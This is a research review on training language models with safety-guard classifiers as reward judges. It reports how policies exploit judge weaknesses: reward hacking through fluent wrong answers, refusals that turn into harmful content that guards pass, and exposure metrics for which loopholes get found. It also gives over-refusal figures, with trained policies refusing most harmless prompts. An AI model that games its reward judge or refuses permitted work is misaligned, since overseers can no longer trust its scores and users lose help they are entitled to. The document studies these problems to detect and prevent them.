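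Harm that both the reward judge and the reference judge miss is not counted in either rate. Suppose a policy gives 20 passed harmful answers per 1,000, and the reference judge detects 15 of them, for a passed-harm rate of 1.5%. If training then leaves 25 such answers but the reference judge detects only 10, the measured rate falls to 1.0% while the true rate rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss disagreed in roughly this way over the WildGuard runs. Because one reference judge can mislead like this, the fall in all 11 Jev runs under Qwen3Guard is more convincing given that gpt-oss also showed a fall in ten. The two reference judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.62.

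### Human labels on the remaining harm

Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses that Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe or Controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of the 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Qwen3Guard had labelled 18 of the 60 Unsafe, which is the label that counts towards the passed-harm rate, and the final human label was "harmful" for two of those.

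At face value, the reference judge overstated the passed-harm rate seven- to nine-fold. The measured rate ended at about 1% in these runs, so the true rate by this standard would be closer to 0.1%. Welbl and colleagues' result suggests that this happens because false alarms make up a larger part of what a classifier still flags once training has removed most of the real harm.

Reference judges also missed some harm. Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed were ultimately labeled harmful, so two must have come from the 98 that Qwen3Guard had also called safe. After adjusting for how common each kind of response was, Lee and colleagues estimate that 0.1% of the responses both judges called safe were harmful. Qwen3Guard may therefore have missed about as much harm as it correctly found. Each of these estimates depends on two responses, so neither is precise.

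The labels are uncertain. The two annotators agreed only a little more than chance (kappa of 0.21), and there was no confident miss that both called harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. Counting an output as harmful if either annotator called it harmful raises the harmful share of the 60 flagged passes from 13.3% to 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each called only one of the ten confident misses harmful. That could mean that even strong models miss the same harms as Jev, or that most of the ten were borderline cases on which reasonable judges differ.

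The audit therefore makes it doubtful that much serious harm remained in the Jev runs' outputs. It can't confirm that the guard passed fewer harmful outputs as training went on, because all the audited responses came from the last 50 steps. It also didn't cover the binary or WildGuard runs. Applying the seven- to nine-fold correction to the binary runs' final 3.9% and 3.7% would be a guess, since a different reward may leave a different mix of real harm and false alarms.

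### How a policy finds a weakness

Research on mathematics, where right answers are known, allows a closer look at how a policy comes to exploit a judge. A judge's weakness has no effect on training until the policy happens to produce a response that falls into it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiplied two quantities that a developer can measure in advance:

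$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the policy produces a pattern} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

A harmful pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes the guard 30% of the time has an exposure of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. One that appears in 0.1% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.0009, so it is rewarded far less often even though the guard is worse at rejecting it.

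Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against seven judges and tracked 14 patterns of empty answer that some judges mistake for correct ones. The model exploited such patterns in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. When the researchers blocked the exploited pattern in two runs and trained again, another pattern took over, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

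These runs make exploitation look easier to start than it is. The original policy produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them. Three control runs without this step showed no exploitation.

Llama may often have produced refusals that turn into answers during the WildGuard runs. It already opened many of its replies to harmful prompts with a refusal, so it only had to change what came next, and WildGuard appears to accept the result often. The same reasoning would explain why a judge can have a glaring weakness that never matters in training, if the policy doesn't produce outputs that exploit it. It would also explain why two policies trained on the same guard may end up producing different kinds of harmful output that the guard passes, if they tended to write different kinds of replies to begin with.

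### Does a more accurate judge leave less to exploit?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The judge, an ordinary language model, saw the problem and the policy's solution but no correct answer, and the reward was a rescaled version of its probability of "Yes, this is correct". Wang measured the depth of exploitation as

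$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, h is 0.5, since half of the possible increase has occurred. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one, and h is the average over steps 101–150.

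| Judge | AUC before training | Depth h | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
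| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The weakest judges ended up accepting nearly every answer from the policy, though almost none were correct. The answers that exploited the judges were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. More accurate judges were exploited less deeply. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the correlation between judge AUC and exploitation depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was also exploited less deeply.

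The weak training recipe complicates the comparison. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller policy showed no clear gain. The judge may therefore not be the reason the smaller policy failed to improve, although that policy's decline under the weaker judges is hard to explain any other way. Wang also examined whether the gap in ability between policy and judge matters more than the judge's accuracy. Two planned comparisons suggested that it does not, but 12 combinations were too few to settle the question.

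Wang's results also limit what developers can infer from Lee and colleagues' success with Jev. Wang's policies exploited their judges under a probability reward, so a graded score does not by itself prevent exploitation.

A team may not be able to choose a safe guard by its accuracy. Wang's judges were general-purpose models not trained for the task, whereas guards are trained classifiers. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge trained for mathematics with the general model it was built from. The trained judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the general model in only one. Jev and WildGuard had almost the same F1 on WildGuardTest (0.768 and 0.763), but quite different kinds of harmful output survived training with each.

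Safety training also differs from mathematics in that a policy can earn full reward on a harmful prompt by refusing. On a hard mathematics problem, it may have almost no way to earn a reward except by fooling the judge, and all the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs was on hard problems. This difference may explain why harmful responses that the guard passed stayed below 4% of all responses in Lee and colleagues' runs, while Wang's weakest judges came to accept nearly every wrong answer. A reward that penalizes refusals of harmful prompts, such as the Qwen team's hybrid, removes that option, and the policy may then find a harmful answer that the guard passes more easily than a safe reply that still helps. Lee and colleagues penalized refusals only on harmless and borderline prompts, so their results do not show how much harm the guard would pass under such a reward.

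## How can a guard be checked, supplemented or replaced as a reward?

Some of a guard's failures appear only during training, so Lee and colleagues propose a series of checks that continue throughout training. A developer can also send doubtful responses to a stronger judge, add a reward for helpfulness, or use a different kind of scorer. Few studies have compared any of these options with a guard on the same policy and training data.

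### Checks before, during and after training

The protocol works for any judge that returns a probability, and it has four stages:

1. Write one yes-or-no question for each label, test the wording on separate data, and then leave it unchanged. Use 100 human-labelled responses to set the gate at the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts are correct.
2. On other human-labelled responses, count the confident misses and the confident false alarms to learn in which direction the judge errs. Test whether an added sentence, such as a claim that the response is safe, changes the verdict.
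3. Train the policy while two reference judges score its responses. Compare the passed-harm rate in the first 50 steps with the rate in steps 150–299. The reward passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change lies wholly below zero, and fails if it lies wholly above. If the interval includes zero, or the second reference judge finds a significant rise, go on to the human audit.
4. Have two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps. Give the same responses to a stronger judge to see whether it would catch what the first judge missed.

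The first stage set the gate for Jev at 0.93, where 95.9% of its confident verdicts were correct. In the second stage, adding sentences to 801 harmful responses changed at most 1.7% of the verdicts and none of the confident ones. In the third stage, seven of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward passed outright and four needed an audit. Both runs with the binary reward failed.

Lee and colleagues fixed only the rule for the gate in advance. They drew the other criteria from the study's results, so testing whether those criteria work would take a new judge and a new set of runs.

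The human audit is the weakest stage. It has no threshold for passing, and auditors cannot resolve the question that prompted the audit using only responses from the end of training. Labelling some responses from early in training as well would help. Lee and colleagues audited only two of the four undecided runs.

The baseline for the third stage is also imperfect, because the policy is already learning during the first 50 steps. Six Llama runs with different rewards started from the same model and random seed, but the share of harmful responses in those steps ranged from 7.7% to 17.1%. Responses sampled before training would make a cleaner baseline.

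### Repeating the checks after an update

A vendor can update its judge at any time. Under the protocol, the developer then repeats the second and third stages and checks that the old gate still meets the 95% rule. A developer who switches to a different judge repeats all four stages.

Updating Jev from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 reduced its confident misses on WildGuardTest from 30 to 29, and it still had no confident false alarms. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of verdicts in every dataset. The old gate remained valid, with 97.3% of confident verdicts correct. Choosing a new gate by the same rule would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two responses, so 100 examples determine the gate only loosely.

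The training check was less informative, because Lee and colleagues used the old version only with Llama and the new one only with Qwen. A difference between those runs could come from either the judge or the policy.

An open guard's weights stay the same until a team changes them. Lee and colleagues took WildGuard through the first three stages. In one run, gpt-oss found a rise in harmful content that the guard had passed. Their rule called for a human audit after such a rise, but they did not carry one out.

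### Sending uncertain responses to a stronger judge

The gate can also let a cheap judge decide the clear cases and leave the rest to a stronger one. This can work well when the two judges make different mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the idea on JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the correct answer from a pair. GPT-6, the stronger judge, corrected 60 of the 75 errors made by Jev, the cheap one.

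Lee and colleagues divided the judging in the same way for a safety reward. When Jev's confidence about a response to a harmful prompt was below 0.93, gpt-4o-mini judged the response instead, and the reward was 1 or 0. For all other responses, the reward was Jev's probability. In another condition, gpt-4o-mini judged every response to a harmful prompt.

The table gives final results in percent, with the two runs of each condition separated by a comma. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound risky. The AlpacaEval column shows how often gpt-oss preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's, so 50 means no change.

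| Policy and reward | Successful HarmBench attacks | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 4.0, 15.3 | 25.6, 15.7 | 22.7, 34.1 |
| Jev, with gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 2.3, 9.7 | 49.7, 39.3 | 17.0, 26.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini for all harmful prompts | 6.0, 7.7 | 29.7, 31.5 | 25.3, 33.1 |
| Jev's probability with helpfulness | 1.7, 3.3 | 42.8, 22.9 | 59.4, 53.2 |
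| WildGuard's probability | 4.0, 6.3 | 59.1, 19.6 | 40.3, 45.2 |
| Qwen before training | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 5.3, 4.7 | 47.8, 76.9 | 16.8, 19.7 |
| Jev, with gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 6.0, 23.7 | 74.3, 17.7 | 13.3, 20.0 |
| gpt-4o-mini for all harmful prompts | 17.0, 19.7 | 19.2, 15.5 | 17.8, 25.6 |
| Jev's probability with helpfulness | 2.7, 11.7 | 70.2, 26.6 | 44.1, 46.5 |

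On Llama, sending uncertain cases to gpt-4o-mini raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by about 24 percentage points in both runs. Attack success was lower than with Jev alone, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On Qwen, one of the two runs ended with almost the same attack success as the untrained model.

False alarms are a likely reason for the extra refusals. The human audit included 40 responses that Jev was uncertain about, nine of which were harmful according to the final human labels. The delegate, gpt-4o-mini, caught seven of the nine but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones. In training, each such error removes the whole reward from an acceptable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged eight harmless ones, so it might cause fewer extra refusals, but Lee and colleagues did not train with it.

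Delegation also mixes two reward scales. Suppose a group has seven refusals, each with a harm probability of 0.01 and so a reward of 0.99, and one answer with an uncertain guard score that gpt-4o-mini labels harmless, which receives a reward of 1. GRPO turns this gap of 0.01 into an advantage of about +2.6 for the answer. If gpt-4o-mini is wrong, training strongly favours a harmful answer over seven refusals. This may partly explain why the harmful share of responses rose from 11.1% to 14.3% in one of the Llama runs.

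Runs that used gpt-4o-mini could also be unstable. In one Llama run where gpt-4o-mini judged all harmful prompts, the attack success rate fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200. Lee and colleagues recommend testing several checkpoints and using general-purpose judges only for monitoring.

### Why routing by confidence leaves confident misses in place

The stronger judge never receives a confident miss, because the guard's confidence is by definition above the gate. A stricter gate forwards more of these errors, but it also forwards more responses overall. Raising Jev's gate to 0.99 would reduce confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, but would increase the share of all responses that need a second judge from 19% to 63%.

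Sending a response to a second judge corrects the guard's error only if the second judge recognises it. Of the ten confident misses in the human audit, gpt-4o-mini caught none, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others. In this small sample, a stronger judge would have changed very little even if it had seen every response.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often judges share errors outside safety. General-purpose judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the right answers. These results may differ from JudgeBench's because the tasks differ. A stronger model can often work out which of two answers is correct, but more reasoning does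 not settle where to draw the line for harm or quality.

A router could use something other than confidence. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model to compare two responses and to estimate how unfamiliar each comparison was. Its output is

$$p = \frac{g}{u}$$

where g is the raw preference for one response over the other, and u starts at 1 and grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. A pair of equally good responses has a g near zero. An unfamiliar pair has a high u even when g is large, so routing by u can in principle forward an error that the model makes with a strong preference. Xu and colleagues sent the pairs with a high u to DeepSeek-R1.

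On RewardBench, a test of reward models, forwarding a selected 42.5% of the pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while forwarding the same number at random raised it to 89.1%. But on the safety pairs, selective forwarding raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random forwarding raised it to 91.6%. On the safety part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, selective forwarding did better than random forwarding, at 92.7% against 91.6%.

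Xu and colleagues also used the router in reinforcement learning on general prompts, where it raised scores on a benchmark of open-ended requests slightly more than random routing did. They did not test the trained models' safety. Lee and colleagues left this method out because it compares pairs of responses, whereas Jev scores one at a time.

### Adding a reward for helpfulness

In the basic runs, Lee and colleagues rewarded responses to harmless and borderline prompts with one minus the probability of a refusal, so a hasty answer received the same reward as a thorough one. Llama's average answer on AlpacaEval shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, and the starting model's answers won most comparisons against the trained models' answers.

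The helpfulness version changes the reward on these prompts to

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4} - p_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is Jev's expected rating of the answer's helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. An excellent answer earns about 1 and a flat refusal about −1. The reward on harmful prompts stays the same.

With this term, Llama beat its starting version on AlpacaEval in 59.4% and 53.2% of comparisons. Its answers were still shorter than the original ones, so gpt-oss was not simply choosing the longer text, although Lee and colleagues did not check its choices against people's. Qwen's win rate was much higher than with the basic reward but stayed below 50%. Attack success was lower than with the basic reward in three of the four runs.

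The term did not solve over-refusal. Two Qwen policies trained with the same recipe refused 70.2% and 26.6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 17.9% before training, even though the training pool included similar borderline prompts from a larger OR-Bench set. Because the two runs differed by 44 points, a single run is weak evidence of how often a policy trained this way will refuse.

Jev can rate helpfulness because it answers any question a developer writes. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard can detect refusals but do not rate the quality of an answer, so a team that uses either needs another scorer for helpfulness. The Qwen team used one in its hybrid reward.

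### Four grades from a language model

Sun and colleagues replace the single safety signal with four grades in their method, SAVeR². For a harmful prompt, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}$$

GPT-4o gives each grade from 0 to 1, and the weights α are all 1 by default. The reasoning grade depends on whether the trace names the risks in the request and contains no harmful content. The other grades cover whether the response is harmless, whether the answer follows from the trace, and whether it offers constructive advice along with a refusal. Before training, another model writes guidelines for each prompt, such as the risks a good trace should mention.

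A stock refusal cannot earn full marks under this scheme. A response loses half of the reasoning grade if its trace never mentions the danger. It loses half of the harmlessness grade unless it helps the user within safe limits, for example by explaining the refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

Sun and colleagues say the harmlessness grade covers both the trace and the answer, but their published grading prompt gives GPT-4o only the answer. Harmful detail in the trace therefore directly lowers the score by only half a point out of a possible four.

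The guidelines make the grades more accurate. They reduced GPT-4o's average error relative to human scores from 0.158 to 0.101, and that of a much smaller grader, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.279 to 0.201. People agreed with GPT-4o's grades on 90% to 94% of the responses they checked.

Sun and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time from the training of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Higher scores are better in every column. The Beyond Safe Answers column combines the scores for reasoning and answers.

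| Version | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Beyond Safe Answers | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 | 93.1 |
| No reasoning grade | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 92.2 |
| No harmlessness grade | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 | 90.6 |
| No consistency grade | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 | 91.8 |
| No general reasoning data | 98.3 | 99.2 | 61.9 | 90.6 |
| No gradient correction | 98.9 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 90.6 |

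The harmlessness grade, the closest to a guard's verdict, matters most for keeping answers safe. The reasoning and consistency grades matter mainly for the combined score. Sun and colleagues report no results without the usefulness grade, so its contribution is unknown.

The gradient correction in the last row protects abilities such as mathematics. A gradient is the direction in which an update would move the weights. If the safety gradient $g_s$ points partly against the gradient for general reasoning $g_r$, the method removes the opposing part:

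$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

The correction leaves the safety gradient unchanged when the two directions don't conflict. Without the correction, the model solved about 12 fewer of the 500 mathematics problems. A team could apply the same correction to a guard's reward.

SAVeR² also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7% across three tests. Adding harmless prompts to the training, graded separately for reasoning, consistency and usefulness, reduced this rate to 22.3% but lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. The scores in the study's main comparison match the version trained without harmless prompts, so the highest safety scores appear to come from a model that refuses almost half of harmless requests.

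Four grades per response are expensive. If every prompt were harmful, a run with 76,800 rollouts would need 307,200 grades. A cheaper grader may be enough, since training with Qwen2.5-7B's grades gave an average safety score of 97.5% on two benchmarks, compared with 98.7% with GPT-4o's. Llama Guard was used to measure safety on both benchmarks but was not used in the reward.

### Continuous scores and pairwise comparisons

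ArmoRM, the general reward model behind Beacon, is the same size as Llama Guard 3 and should cost about as much to run. Chen and colleagues combine its scores for safety, utility and honesty according to the kind of prompt:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ \min\left(r_{\text{safety}},\ \dfrac{r_{\text{safety}} + r_{\text{utility}} + r_{\text{honesty}}}{3}\right) & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

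A response in the wrong format gets zero reward. If a refusal of a harmless request scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, its reward is 0.6 instead of 0.9. When Chen and colleagues stopped treating harmless prompts differently, Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Human labels support Beacon's safety gains on Qwen3-8B. Its average safety error was 1.94% according to people and 1.88% according to the automated judges, compared with 16.78% and 15.52% for plain GRPO. How much the continuous scores contributed is less clear. Beacon's filter for high-contrast responses, without the other components, had an error of 5.2%. That is a large gain for a step that only discards a quarter of the responses, and a change from binary to continuous rewards could account for some of it, but Chen and colleagues do not specify which reward that version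 used.

A judge can also compare responses with each other instead of scoring them separately. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) does this for models that use tools over several steps. For every pair of responses to a task, a language model picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win counts as 1 and a tie as ½, and the total is the response's reward. Responses that would have received the same label can then get different rewards. But a group of eight responses needs 28 comparisons instead of eight separate scores.

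### Comparisons with a guard reward

The table compares the main alternatives. The third column counts judge calls for a group of eight responses to a harmful prompt.

| Scorer | What it measures | Calls | Comparison with a guard on the same policy and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Probability of harm | 8 | WildGuard, on Llama |
| gpt-4o-mini | Harmful or not | 8 | WildGuard, on Llama, but with a probability instead of a yes-or-no reward |
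| SAVeR² | Four grades for trace and answer | 32 | None; the baseline's safety signal has no named source |
| ArmoRM, in Beacon | Safety, utility and honesty | 8 | None; the judge behind the binary rewards is unnamed |
| Qwen3-32B, used by Zhao and colleagues | Safety and helpfulness on five points | 8 | None |

SAVeR² and Beacon also change other parts of the training, so their advantage over plain GRPO is little evidence of what would happen if a team replaced only the guard. There is also little evidence on the effect of replacing only the guard with an in-house classifier like DeepSeek's or with a guard specialised for reasoning traces.

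The one direct comparison of probability rewards, between Jev and WildGuard on Llama, has no clear winner. Attack success with WildGuard was the same as with Jev in one run and lower in the other, and the policy lost less quality on AlpacaEval. But the policy also refused more harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard and had higher harm scores on StrongREJECT. WildGuard also supplied the reward for not refusing in those runs, so some of these differences may come from its refusal label. Lee and colleagues did not combine WildGuard with a helpfulness term, although that term brought the largest gain in answer quality with Jev.
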